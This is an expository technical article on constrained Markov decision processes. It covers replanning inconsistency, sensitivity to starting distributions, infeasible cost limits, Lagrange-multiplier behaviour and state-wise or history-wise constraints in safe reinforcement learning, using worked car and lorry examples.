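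The car has the same problem. At $\beta = 0.25$ its plan is to brake in a skid and then go fast half the time. Suppose it replans on arriving in A, with A as the starting state and a fresh limit of 1. Going fast from A costs exactly 1, so the new plan is to go fast every time. A car that replans whenever it is in A has an average cost of 1.5. Even if it keeps to the original plan in episodes that start in A and replans only after braking, the average is $0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 3 = 1.125$. Each plan meets its own limit, but the resulting behaviour breaks the designer's limit because the fresh limit doesn't include the cost of 2 already incurred by braking.

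Replanning at least earns the car more reward, but the traveller in Osogami and Morimura's (2015) *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state* gains nothing from it. She wants the shortest expected journey whose variance is at most 360 squared minutes, and she can drive through a north or a south junction. Traffic is busy with probability 0.2, and she finds out whether it is busy when she reaches the junction. The north route takes 60 minutes in normal traffic and 120 in busy traffic, so its variance is 576, which exceeds the limit. The best plan is to drive to the south junction, cross over to the north one if traffic is normal, and otherwise drive straight on. This takes 71.2 minutes on average, with a variance of 358.5.

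If she replans at the south junction in busy traffic, driving straight on has a variance of 1,124 and crossing over has a variance of zero, so she crosses over in busy traffic too. She now always drives through both junctions, which takes five minutes longer than the north route in any traffic and has the same excessive variance of 576.

Her limit is on variance, whereas Altman's limits are on expected cost. Osogami and Morimura prove that when the objective is an expectation, replanning is harmless if every policy that meets the constraint now will still meet it in every state it may reach later, but limits on expected cost do not generally have this property.

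### Keeping track of what is left

Chong and colleagues show that a version of Bellman's principle still holds. Under standard conditions on the multiplier, the rest of an optimal plan is optimal for a problem with an adjusted limit. In Haviv's example, the half of the runs that never reach $y$ contribute $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ of the 0.125 allowed. That leaves 0.025 for the other half, which means a limit of 0.05 for a process that has reached $y$, and only action $a$ meets this limit.

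For the car at $\beta = 0.25$, episodes that start in A contribute 0.375 to the average cost and braking contributes 0.5. This leaves 0.125 for the quarter of episodes that reach A by braking, so each may incur a cost of 0.5 there. With a limit of 0.5 from A, going fast half the time is optimal, as in the original plan. The limit can also be divided differently. The earlier policy with memory, which always goes slow after a skid, allows no cost after braking and earns the same average reward.

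A controller can also treat the remaining budget as part of the state, as *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) does. If the budget is $b$ and the process incurs a cost $c$, the budget for the rest of the run is $(b-c)/\gamma$, where dividing by $\gamma$ offsets the discounting of later costs. The starting budget may depend on the starting state. If the car's starting budget is 0.5 in A and 2.5 in B, it has 0.5 left after braking and can replan with that amount without exceeding its budget. Tracking the budget makes the state space larger. *Dynamic programming equations for discounted constrained stochastic control* derives optimality equations for limits on expectations. These differ considerably from the standard ones, but applying them repeatedly still leads to a unique solution.

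### Is this a defect?

Haviv blamed the form of the constraint. At $y$ the controller knows that the process has avoided the bad group of states, yet the time other runs spend there rules out action $b$. This conflicts with time consistency, a requirement from stochastic programming that a decision should not depend on scenarios the decision-maker already knows cannot happen. Chong and colleagues take this requirement from Alexander Shapiro.

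The paper's lottery example makes the objection more persuasive. A person wants to limit the expected share of time she spends broke to 0.3. If she loses the lottery, as she almost certainly will, she can keep that share at 0.2 by not buying a yacht. If she wins, she can save or squander the money. When the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the optimal policy is to squander it, because a winner's bankruptcy hardly affects the average. The same problem arises with the car if the designer raises its cost limit to 2. If the car starts in a skid at most a quarter of the time, the optimal policy is to carry on through every skid, at a cost of 5, and to go fast on every clear road.

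Haviv instead proposes a sample-path constraint, which requires the long-run average cost to stay within the limit with probability one, rather than in expectation over all runs. A policy then meets the limit from the starting state only if it also does so from every state it can reach, so the winner in the lottery example may no longer squander her money. Ross and Varadarajan compared the two kinds of limit in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* (1989) and found that they are equivalent for some classes of process but have different optimal policies in many others. Their *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* (1991) proves that if any policy meets a sample-path limit, stationary policies can meet it and come as close as desired to the best reward.

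But no policy meets the sample-path limit in Haviv's example, because half of the runs end up spending 0.2 of their time in bad states whatever the controller does. Chong and colleagues propose limiting only what a decision can influence, which here means the two groups of states that the controller chooses between at $y$. The controller can then choose $b$, which restores consistency, but the overall share of time in bad states becomes 0.15, which exceeds the original limit.

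Whether the dependence on the starting distribution is a defect depends on what the limit is for. If it is a total for a whole fleet, such as a fuel budget or a number of repairs per year, cars on clear roads should use less of it when many others are skidding, and giving every car its own limit would not enforce the total. If the limit is meant to protect each passenger, it should not depend on how often other passengers start in a skid, and an average constraint is the wrong choice.

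### How far the optimal reward can move

A designer who has solved the problem for one starting distribution may want to know how much the answer would change under another. Shwartz and Altman (1991) used a general linear programme to study how the optimal value and policy change with various parameters. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, derive bounds that a designer can compute without solving the problem again for the new distribution.

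Write $V^*(\mu)$ for the highest reward attainable within the limit when the process starts according to $\mu$. Their most useful bound comes from the dual linear programme, in which $\mu$ appears only in the objective. The values $v_0(s)$ and price $\lambda_0$ that solve the dual for a distribution $\mu_0$ therefore still satisfy its conditions for any other distribution $\mu_1$. Since every solution of those conditions gives an upper bound on the attainable reward,

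$$V^*(\mu_1) \le \sum_s \mu_1(s)\,v_0(s) + \lambda_0 d.$$

For the car with $d = 1$, the dual solution from the previous section, for $\beta = 0.25$, gives the bound $3 - 4\beta$, which is exact for every $\beta$ up to 0.5. With $d = 2$ it is exact only over part of the range. The optimal reward is then

$$V^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} 3 + \beta & \text{for } 0 \le \beta \le 0.25, \\ 3.5 - \beta & \text{for } 0.25 \le \beta \le 0.5, \\ 5 - 4\beta & \text{for } 0.5 \le \beta \le 1. \end{cases}$$

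The dual solution at $\beta = 0.4$ gives an upper bound of $3.5 - \beta$ on the reward. This bound is exact for $\beta$ between 0.25 and 0.5, but at $\beta = 1$ it is 2.5, while the car can earn at most 1.

On a graph, the bound is a straight line that touches the curve of optimal rewards and never goes below it, because $V^*$ is concave. Concavity means that a mixture of two starting distributions has an optimal reward at least as high as the same mixture of their two optimal rewards. This follows from mixing the occupancy measures of the two optimal policies in the same proportion. The mixed measure satisfies the flow equations for the mixed distribution, meets the cost limit and gives the mixed reward.

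Their perturbation bound treats a new starting distribution as a change to the right-hand side of the flow equations. It has the form

$$|V^*(\mu_1) - V^*(\mu_0)| \le \|r\|\,\|R^{-1}\|\,\|\mu_1 - \mu_0\|,$$

where $R$ is a matrix built from the state-action pairs that the optimal policy uses and the limits that it does not exhaust. A second version uses the dual solution, and Tercan and Ozay take the smaller of the two. Unlike the duality bound, this one also bounds the reward from below.

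The upper and lower bounds are derived from a theorem that limits how far the primal and dual solutions can move. The theorem is stated for changes of any size, but it cannot hold that generally. With $d = 2$, the car's price jumps from 0 to 1/2 as $\beta$ passes 0.25, however small the change in $\beta$. The upper bound remains valid because $V^*$ is concave, but the lower bound is reliable only while the optimal policy keeps using the same actions and exhausting the same limits. Once either changes, the optimal reward may fall much more steeply.

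A third bound uses concavity directly, but it requires solving the problem for the uniform distribution and for each starting state separately. It cannot be used for the car with $d = 1$, because no policy meets that limit from B.

Tercan and Ozay compared the bounds on 100 randomly generated problems with 100 states, three actions and two constraints. They also tested a pendulum that must balance upright above a water surface, with separate limits on time under water and energy used. They divided its positions and speeds into 2,500 states. The table gives the median gap between the upper bound and the true optimum, as a percentage of the optimum. Distance is the largest difference, over all sets of states, between a set's probability under the old distribution and its probability under the new one.

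| Problem and bound | Distance 0.25–0.5 | Distance 0.5–0.75 | Distance 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, duality | 0.014 | 0.048 | 0.297 |
| Random, perturbation | 1.988 | 3.692 | 9.108 |
| Random, concavity | 9.006 | 18.703 | 61.241 |
| Pendulum, duality | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Pendulum, perturbation | 0.123 | 0.254 | 0.342 |

The duality bound is very close even for distant distributions. But these results are medians, and randomly generated problems may not contain a state as costly as the car's skid.

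### Regret when a policy breaks the limit

The usual measure of a policy's shortfall is its regret, the optimal reward minus the policy's own. Regret can be misleading when the policy exceeds the cost limit. The car's policy for $\beta = 0.25$ earns 2 at $\beta = 0.4$, where the best permitted policy earns 1.4, so its regret is $-0.6$ and it looks better than optimal. Tercan and Ozay instead use a pair of numbers. A policy has $(\delta, \varepsilon)$-regret if its cost exceeds the limit $d$ by at most $\delta$ and its reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best attainable under the relaxed limit $d + \delta$. At $\beta = 0.4$ the car has $(0.3, 0)$-regret because it exceeds the limit by 0.3, but no policy within the relaxed limit earns more. At $\beta = 0.1$ it has $(0, 0.6)$-regret because it stays within the limit but earns 0.6 less than the best permitted policy.

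Replacing the optimal reward in this definition with the duality bound leaves one linear inequality for reward and one for each limit. If a starting distribution satisfies them all, the policy is certain to meet the limits and have a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ for that distribution. Tercan and Ozay tested three pendulum policies this way, each optimal for a different starting distribution, on 100 random distributions with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The policy for starts near the top passed on 26% of them, the policy for starts near the bottom on 1%, and the policy for uniform starts on 51%. Solving the problem again for every sample gave the true shares, 33%, 1% and 51%, but took about 16 minutes, compared with 0.03 seconds for the test.

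The policies failed for different reasons. A pendulum that starts near the top needs little force to stay there, so the first policy could use a lot of force in other positions without much effect on its average. It exceeded the energy limit from most other starting distributions. The other two policies met the limits from more starting distributions but sometimes used too little force, which lost them some reward. The bottom policy's 1% is partly due to a strict threshold, since the reward for a single step can be as low as $-16.27$.

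They also estimated the top policy's worst regret over all mixtures of three distributions on which it had failed the test. The duality bound is linear, so they only had to check it at the three distributions. The true regret may be highest at some other mixture, so they searched by sampling. The bound gave 0.29 and the search gave 0.24, so the worst regret lies between the two. This calculation compares only rewards and assumes that the policy meets the limits for every mixture, but when the top policy failed the test, it was usually because it exceeded the energy limit.

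## When the cost limit cannot be met

A cost limit can fail in three ways that are easy to confuse. The average cost may exceed the limit under every policy. The average may be within the limit while the cost from one starting state exceeds it. Or each starting state may have a policy that meets its own limit, although no single stationary policy meets them all.

### No policy meets the average

With one cost, the minimum-cost policy settles whether the problem has a solution. No policy has a lower cost value from any state, so every policy $\pi$ satisfies

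$$V_c^{\pi}(\mu) = \sum_s \mu(s)\,V_c^{\pi}(s) \;\ge\; \sum_s \mu(s)\,V_c^*(s),$$

with equality for the minimum-cost policy. Some policy therefore meets the limit if and only if $\sum_s \mu(s)V_c^*(s) \le d$. For the car this sum is $(1-\beta)\times 0 + \beta \times 2 = 2\beta$, which is why the problem with $d = 1$ has no solution once $\beta$ exceeds 0.5. At $\beta = 0.51$ the linear programme returns no policy at all, even though 49% of episodes start on a clear road, where the car can avoid all cost.

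### The average hides a bad start

The optimal stationary policy for $\beta = 0.25$ meets the average limit, but its cost from B is 2.5, which is 1.5 above that limit. Of this excess, 1 is unavoidable because $V_c^*(B) = 2$. The other 0.5 comes from going fast after braking. The car could avoid this, but the average constraint gives it no reason to, because going fast in A adds the same amount to the average wherever the episode started.

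When skids are rare and the cost limit is 2, the optimal policy is to carry on through every skid, even though braking and then going slow would meet the limit from both starting states.

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, object to average constraints partly for this reason, and also because the average doesn't show which states are unsafe. Their example is a vehicle that has to stop before an obstacle and can slow down by at most 5 metres per second squared. From speed $v$ it needs $v^2/10$ metres to stop, so at 20 metres per second it will hit anything closer than 40 metres, whatever the policy. No policy could then meet a requirement that every possible start be safe. Ma and colleagues found that learning under an average constraint reproduced the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions poorly.

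### Separate limits that conflict

Suppose each state $s$ has its own limit $d(s)$, and from each state some policy, possibly a different one for each state, meets that limit. If there is only one cost function, a single stationary policy meets every limit. The lowest cost value from $s$ is $V_c^*(s)$, so $V_c^*(s) \le d(s)$ for every $s$. The stationary minimum-cost policy attains $V_c^*(s)$ from every state, so it meets all the limits.

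This argument applies only to upper limits on the cost. A lower limit, such as a minimum number of safety inspections, is an upper limit on the negative of the cost. That negative is a second cost, and the policy that minimizes it may choose different actions from the policy that minimizes the original cost.

As an example of such a conflict, suppose lorries start at either X, a fuel depot, or Y, a yard for tall loads. Both lead to junction Z, where a lorry can take a tunnel or go under a low bridge. The tunnel incurs one unit of cost 1, and the bridge incurs one unit of cost 2. Fuel may not go through the tunnel, so the limit on cost 1 from X is zero. Tall loads may not go under the bridge, so the limit on cost 2 from Y is zero. There are no other costs or limits.

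Each start can meet its own limit. But a stationary policy has only one probability $p$ of choosing the tunnel at Z, so

$$V_{c_1}^{\pi}(X) = \gamma p, \qquad V_{c_2}^{\pi}(Y) = \gamma(1-p).$$

The two costs add up to $\gamma$, so at least one of them is $\gamma/2$ or more, and no stationary policy meets both limits. Letting the policy depend on the time step does not help, because lorries from both places reach Z after one step.

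A policy that depends on the starting state resolves the conflict by sending lorries from X under the bridge and lorries from Y through the tunnel. In general, if every starting state has a policy that meets its limits, the controller can follow the policy for the state it started in. Adding the starting state to the current state, which here splits Z into two states, makes the combined policy stationary again. It also enlarges the state space, to as many as one copy of each state for every starting state.

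The theorem that stationary policies suffice still holds, because it concerns averages over the starting distribution. If half the lorries start at X, the matching stationary policy sends half of all lorries through the tunnel. Both average costs stay the same, but half of the fuel lorries now go through the tunnel.

*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) gives a similar example with only one cost. Two equally likely starts lead to a shared state, where one action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other has no reward or cost. The cost limit is 0 from one start and 1 from the other. As the minimum-cost argument implies, a stationary policy can still meet both limits, but only by always choosing the zero-cost action, which gives no reward. A policy that distinguishes the starts can meet them with an expected return of $\gamma/2$.

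### Testing whether the limits are attainable

To check whether a limit on a single cost can be met, a designer can ignore the reward, solve the ordinary Markov decision problem of minimising cost, and compare $\sum_s \mu(s)V_c^*(s)$ with the limit $d$. If the starting distribution $\mu$ changes, the designer only needs to recompute this average, because $V_c^*$ does not depend on $\mu$.

Several costs need a joint test. Suppose a lorry starts at Z and the limit on each cost is 0.4. Either cost alone can be zero, so both would pass the test separately. But they always add up to 1, so no policy keeps both at 0.4. A linear programme over occupancy measures can detect this. It can also find the smallest amount $t$ by which the designer would have to raise all the limits:

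$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{x \ge 0,\; t}\;\; & t \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & \sum_{s,a} c_k(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le d_k + t \;\text{ for every } k, \\
& \text{the flow equations for } x.
\end{aligned}$$

This programme has a solution whenever the costs are finite, because a large enough $t$ makes any policy acceptable. The original limits can be met if and only if the smallest $t$ is zero or negative. For the lorry it is 0.1, so they cannot be met.

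To test separate limits for separate starts, a designer can run one such programme per start, with $\mu$ concentrated on that start. If all of them are feasible, a policy whose choice of actions can depend on the starting state will meet every limit. Finding a single stationary policy that meets them all also requires the occupancy measures for the different starts to have the same proportions of actions in every state, which is not a linear condition.

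It can also be hard to test whether the limits can be met when they apply only to averages. Feinberg's proof about round trips showed that this test is NP-hard for deterministic stationary policies, but his construction needs two limits. With a single upper limit, the test is easy even for these policies because some minimum-cost policy is deterministic.

Different discount factors can also make the test harder. Someone who cares about collisions over the next minute and engine wear over the next year might discount the two costs differently. Each discount factor has its own occupancy measure, and the same policy must produce all of them. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites Feinberg's 2000 result that the test is NP-hard for $m$ states and $2m-1$ constraints with distinct discount factors. The number of discount factors in this result grows with the number of states, so it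 does not rule out an efficient test for two or three discount factors.

All of these tests require the transition probabilities. When a system has to learn by trial and error, the designer can first train it to minimise cost alone and then measure its average cost. If this is below the limit, the limit is attainable. If not, the limit may be unattainable, or the training may have failed to find the minimum-cost policy.

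### What happens to the multiplier

Many learning methods alternate between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price. The usual adjustment, as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, is

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big\{0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,\big(V_c^{\pi_k}(\mu) - d\big)\big\},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The price rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it. If no policy meets the limit, the price can only rise.

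Suppose three quarters of the car's episodes start in a skid and the limit is 1. The average cost is then at least 1.5, so each update raises the multiplier by at least $0.5\alpha$. The table shows what happens if the car finds the best policy for each value of the multiplier before the next update.

| Multiplier | In B | In A | Cost from A | Cost from B | Average cost | Rise per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
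| below 1/2 | carry on | go fast | 1 | 5 | 4 | $3\alpha$ |
| between 1/2 and 2 | brake | go fast | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | $1.5\alpha$ |
| above 2 | brake | go slow | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | $0.5\alpha$ |

With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a multiplier that starts at zero, the multiplier passes 2 after 117 updates and reaches about 51 after 10,000. From the 117th update onwards, the car always goes slow on a clear road. An episode that starts there could go fast and still meet the limit, since going fast has a cost of exactly 1, and it would earn 3 instead of 1. But the cost of the skids, which no choice on the clear road can remove, has raised the shared multiplier until the penalty for going fast outweighs the extra reward. With a separate multiplier for each starting state, as in the method of Ma and colleagues, only the multipliers of the unattainable starts would grow without bound.

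An exact solver would still never choose to wait, however large the multiplier. A learning system has to estimate costs, and with a multiplier of 50, an error of 0.02 in an estimated cost counts as much as a whole unit of reward, so the system might wait on a clear road. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) warns that a growing multiplier can destabilise training, because many common methods are sensitive to large values and large swings. In that work the multiplier grows early in training, before the system has learned to meet an attainable requirement, but with an unattainable limit it never stops growing.

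A large multiplier also falls slowly. Suppose the weather improves after those 10,000 updates and $\beta$ falls to 0.25. The car's policy now has an average cost of 0.5, so the multiplier falls by only 0.005 per update and takes almost 9,900 updates to return to 2. Until then, the car receives a reward of 1 per episode, when it could receive 2 within the limit. Achiam and colleagues saw a related effect in simulated tasks with a single moving point. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 ensured that the system met its limit but could substantially reduce the reward.

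### Loosening the limit by the smallest amount

One repair is to raise the limit until some policy meets it. For the car at $\beta = 0.75$, the smallest such limit is 1.5. Only minimum-cost policies meet this limit, and the best of them brakes in a skid and goes slow on a clear road. The rising multiplier had already produced this policy, so raising the limit to 1.5 makes the problem solvable but does not improve the car's behaviour.

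The multiplier can still grow during learning with a limit of 1.5, the lowest achievable average cost. Every error that pushes the cost above 1.5 raises the multiplier, which can never come back down because the average cost cannot fall below the limit. A designer who wants stable training has to set the limit above 1.5. With a limit of 1.75, for example, the car could go fast on a quarter of its passes through A.

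When there are several limits, there are many ways to loosen them. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros, 2024) presents a method for known transition probabilities that also works when the limits cannot be met. It alternates between two sets of occupancy measures, those that policies can produce and those that meet the limits. If the sets do not overlap, the step-to-step change in one of the algorithm's variables converges to the shortest shift that would make them touch. A designer can use this shift to see how the limits would have to move. For ordinary cost limits, the method converges to the policy with the best objective among those that meet the shifted limits.

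In practice, the change between steps is an unreliable sign of infeasibility during a run, because it can stay at one value for a while before reaching its final one. Grontas and colleagues instead report a problem as infeasible when the occupancy measure has almost stopped changing but still breaks a limit.

They tested the method on a grid of 625 cells with 45 obstacles, where an agent had to travel from one corner to the opposite one. One limit applied to the discounted frequency of collisions and the other to the length of the journey, on a scale where 1 means never arriving. With a journey limit of 0.9, the agent could meet collision limits of 0.001 and 0.0002, and it took a longer route under the stricter one. Under a collision limit of 0.00002, which it could not meet, it mostly avoided obstacles and headed for its destination only if it happened to end up nearby. When they also tightened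 the journey limit to 0.6, the agent appeared to choose at random between taking a route to the destination that was not safe enough and wandering around a safe area. This may be the closest compromise between the two limits, but a designer might well prefer either behaviour to a random choice.

"Closest" here is measured by the distance between occupancy measures, so the trade-off between collisions and delay depends on the geometry of the problem rather than on anyone's judgement of how bad each one is. The linear programme above at least lets the designer set this trade-off explicitly, by giving each limit its own allowance and weighting the allowances by importance.

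### Capping the multiplier

Another repair is to stop the multiplier at some maximum $U$. Theoretical work often does this anyway. Let $\hat\pi$ be a policy that maximises the priced reward at price $U$, and let $\pi_0$ be any other policy. Rearranging $V_r^{\hat\pi}(\mu) - U V_c^{\hat\pi}(\mu) \ge V_r^{\pi_0}(\mu) - U V_c^{\pi_0}(\mu)$ gives

$$V_c^{\hat\pi}(\mu) \;\le\; V_c^{\pi_0}(\mu) + \frac{V_r^{\hat\pi}(\mu) - V_r^{\pi_0}(\mu)}{U} \;\le\; V_c^{\pi_0}(\mu) + \frac{H}{U},$$

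where total rewards lie between 0 and $H$. If some $\pi_0$ meets the limit, then $\hat\pi$ exceeds it by at most $H/U$. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) uses a fixed multiplier of $2H/\varepsilon$ and guarantees a violation of at most $\varepsilon$, without assuming that any policy is strictly under the limits.

Other methods also loosen the limit. If some policy meets the original limit, raising the limit by $\tau$ gives that policy slack of at least $\tau$, and the earlier bound from Slater's condition then shows that the optimal multiplier is at most $H/\tau$. The guarantee in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) therefore needs a cap on the multiplier above $H/\tau$. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) allows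 a violation of $\varepsilon$ and uses a cap of order $1/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$. This cap has the same form because total discounted rewards are at most of order $1/(1-\gamma)$.

These guarantees assume that some policy meets the original limits. If none does, taking $\pi_0$ to be the minimum-cost policy shows that the average cost is still within $H/U$ of the lowest attainable, so a high cap keeps the cost close to that minimum. But once the multiplier reaches its cap, the policy maximises $r - Uc$, and the limit $d$ no longer has any effect. The cap is then a fixed penalty, and designers must choose its size, which is the problem that led them to use limits.

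For the car at $\beta = 0.75$, capping the multiplier at 5 leads to braking and going slow. A cap of 1 leads to braking and going fast, which is what a car starting on a clear road should do, but it raises the cost of starting in a skid from 2 to 3. A cap of 1 would also make the car exceed limits it could meet. At $\beta = 0.25$, it would always brake and go fast, at an average cost of 1.5. The cap therefore has to be above 2, the optimal multiplier for attainable limits. The main benefit of the cap in this example is that the car recovers faster when the weather improves, since the multiplier takes only about 600 updates to fall from 5 to 2.

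### Recovery steps for the whole policy

Some methods set the reward aside whenever the average cost is too high. One of these is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues designed for policies in the form of neural networks. At each update, CPO looks for the largest estimated gain in reward among policies that are close to the current one and appear to meet the limit. If there is no such policy nearby, it takes a recovery step that only lowers the cost:

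$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}F^{-1}b}}\;F^{-1}b.$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $b$ is the gradient of the average cost. The matrix $F$ measures how strongly a change in the parameters shifts the action probabilities, and $\delta$ limits the size of that shift. The formula gives the step that lowers the estimated cost most within this limit. A search along the same direction then shortens the step if necessary.

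Achiam and colleagues introduced the recovery step because estimation errors can push a policy over an attainable limit. In their experiments with simulated robots, CPO brought the cost close to the limit in every task, so those results do not show what it does when the limit is unattainable. For the car at $\beta = 0.75$, once the nearby policies all exceed the limit, every later update is a recovery step. The car learns to brake and never go fast, but the updates do not favor going slow over waiting, because the step does not use reward and both actions have zero cost. The car can therefore do worse than under a rising multiplier, which keeps the reward in the objective.

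*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) includes the reward gradient in the recovery step, to give up as little reward as possible while lowering the cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) also constrains rare high costs and recovers in stages. It first lowers the average cost, then deals with the constraint on rare high costs, and only then returns to reward. If no policy can bring the average cost within its limit, the method never leaves the first stage. The correction in *CSPO* (2026) addresses the overshooting and oscillation that ordinary multiplier updates can cause on the way back to the limit, so it helps only if some policy meets the limit.

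Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization (CRPO; Xu, Liang and Lan, 2020) has no multiplier. At each iteration it estimates the average costs. If all of them are within their limits plus a small tolerance $\eta$, it takes one step to increase reward and adds the current policy to a list. Otherwise it picks a cost that is too high and takes one step to reduce it. Xu and colleagues point out that CRPO switches back to increasing reward as soon as the costs are within tolerance, whereas a multiplier may need many updates to fall. With CRPO, the car would avoid the 9,900 slow updates after the weather improves.

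CRPO finishes by returning a policy drawn at random from the list. If the limit is unattainable, the list stays empty and there is no policy to return, unless the tolerance covers the gap or the estimates are too low. At $\beta = 0.75$ this happens for any tolerance below 0.5. When several limits conflict, the algorithm can also keep lowering one cost while raising another. For the lorry at Z with limits of 0.4, a step that lowers the use of the tunnel raises the use of the bridge. The convergence guarantees are relative to the best policy that meets the limits, so they do not apply if no policy does.

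CPO and CRPO both use the average cost to decide whether to pursue reward, so frequent skids also change what the car does after starting on a clear road. A policy that takes the start into account could go fast from A, which meets the limit at a cost of 1, and brake and then go slow from B, which gives the lowest possible cost there, 2. At $\beta = 0.75$ this policy earns an average reward of 1.5, compared with 1 for braking and always going slow. But its average cost is 1.75, which exceeds the smallest loosened limit of 1.5, so a recovery step would move away from it. No stationary policy can reproduce it from both starts, because a car that has just braked in a skid is in the same state A as one that started on a clear road.

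## Requiring the limit from every state and after every history

An average constraint does not protect individual starting states because it adds their costs together. A state-wise constraint fixes this directly by requiring $V_c^{\pi}(s) \le d$ from every starting state $s$.

### One multiplier for each state

Ma and colleagues built their method, Feasible Actor-Critic, around this requirement. Each starting state has its own multiplier $\lambda(s)$, and the policy maximises

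$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\Big[V_r^{\pi}(s) - \lambda(s)\big(V_c^{\pi}(s) - d\big)\Big].$$

Each multiplier follows the usual update, but uses the cost from its own state instead of the average. When there are infinitely many states, a separate multiplier cannot be stored for each, so a neural network learns $\lambda$ as a function of the state.

Ma and colleagues can use the multipliers to sort the states, since the multiplier grows without bound for a start from which the limit is unattainable. A multiplier of zero means the limit does not restrict the policy from that state. A finite positive multiplier means the policy meets the limit exactly and could earn more without it. An infinite multiplier means the state is infeasible, so the limit cannot be met from it. A network never outputs infinity, so they chose a cut-off for infeasibility by rule of thumb and used 2 in their experiments. In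 one test episode, the multiplier rose above the cut-off when moving blocks came close, and the simulated robot turned and waited until they had passed.

A large multiplier is evidence that the limit cannot be met, but not proof. A limit that can be met with very little slack can also need a very large multiplier, and the multiplier for a starting state from which the limit cannot be met may still be small early in training.

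It is less clear what the method should do from a start that cannot meet the limit. Ma and colleagues apply the constraint only to starts that can meet it, but their objective includes a multiplier for every start. In each state, their algorithm favours actions with a high value of $Q_r(s,a) - \lambda(s)\,Q_c(s,a)$, where $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the reward and cost values of taking action $a$ and then following the current policy. The multiplier $\lambda(s)$ is that of the current state, wherever the episode started. For the car with a limit of 1, the constraint, the objective and the algorithm lead to three different policies.

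| Version | In B | In A | Cost from A | Cost from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit only on attainable starts | carry on | go fast | 1 | 5 |
| Multiplier of the starting state | brake | go slow | 0 | 2 |
| Multiplier of the current state | brake | go fast | 1 | 3 |

In the first version nothing limits the cost from B, so the car maximises reward there. In the second, the growing multiplier for B also penalises going fast in A, because episodes from B pass through A after braking. The third treats a car that has just braked as if it were starting afresh on a clear road. This version does not reach the lowest possible cost from B, although Ma and colleagues describe their method as finding the safest possible policy for infeasible states.

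The algorithm was tested on two simulated tasks in which a robot collects rewards among obstacles. The cost limit allowed at most 10% of the robot's actions to be dangerous. The comparison methods were CPO and two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and PPO, each with a single multiplier.

| Task and measure | Feasible Actor-Critic | CPO | TRPO, one multiplier | PPO, one multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
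| Point-Button: episodes over the limit, of 100 | 3 | 73 | 52 | 66 |
| Point-Button: dangerous actions | 6.4% | 13.2% | 10.5% | 11.1% |
| Point-Button: return | 17.1 | 25.7 | 18.8 | 20.5 |
| Car-Goal: episodes over the limit, of 100 | 8 | 77 | 69 | 47 |
| Car-Goal: dangerous actions | 6.1% | 16.7% | 12.3% | 9.8% |
| Car-Goal: return | 7.5 | 18.6 | 12.5 | 11.0 |

The methods with one multiplier came close to the limit on average but exceeded it in about half of all episodes or more. Feasible Actor-Critic exceeded it far less often, but its average was also well below 10%, and the other methods might have done much better with a stricter average limit. Feasible Actor-Critic also uses a different underlying learning algorithm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separate multipliers. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that training can still oscillate and is sensitive to how the multiplier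 network is updated.

State-wise limits usually reduce the reward. Ma and colleagues prove that when every start can meet the limit, a policy that meets it from each start also meets it on average, so the state-wise problem allows fewer policies. They also give a theorem, under convexity assumptions, that the optimal reward of the state-wise problem is at least as high as that of the average problem. Both results can hold only if the two optimal rewards are equal, but they differ widely in the car example. With a limit of 2 and a quarter of episodes starting in a skid, the average constraint allows a reward of 3.25, but the car then carries on through skids at a cost of 5. Under a state-wise limit of 2, a stationary policy has to brake in B and never go fast in A, which earns only 1.

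*Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (Chang, 2023) avoids unattainable limits by taking them from an existing policy. The designer supplies a threshold policy, and the new policy may not cost more than the threshold policy from any state. The threshold policy itself meets these limits, so they can always be met. One way to find a better policy is to allow an action only if taking it once, and then following the threshold policy, costs no more than following the threshold policy throughout. Any policy made up of allowed actions meets all the limits, and ordinary dynamic programming finds the one with the highest reward from every state. This reward is only a lower bound on what is possible, because the test can rule out an action that would have a low cost if later actions changed too. The limits are also only as strict as the threshold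 policy, so if that policy carries on through skids, the limit from B is 5.

### Limits that apply along the way

A limit that applies only at the start can still allow a policy to behave badly later. A robot may have a low expected number of collisions when it sets out, because it rarely enters crowds, and yet be reckless whenever it does enter one. Gan and Mandal therefore require the limit to hold again at every step. Let $h = (s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t)$ be the history up to time $t$, and let $V_c^{\pi}(h)$ be the expected discounted cost from then on, given that history. A subprocess-constrained Markov decision process is the problem

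$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r^{\pi}(s_0) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\pi}(h) \le d(s_t)\;\text{ for every history } h \text{ that } \pi \text{ can produce.}$$

Each state has its own limit $d(s)$. Costs before time $t$ don't count, so low earlier costs cannot offset high later ones. Costs on branches that the process did not take don't count either, which removes the offsetting between different runs that Haviv objected to.

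Stationary policies no longer suffice under this requirement. In Gan and Mandal's example, two starting states lead to a shared state. Every stationary policy that meets the limits earns zero reward, while a policy whose actions also depend on the starting state can earn $\gamma/2$.

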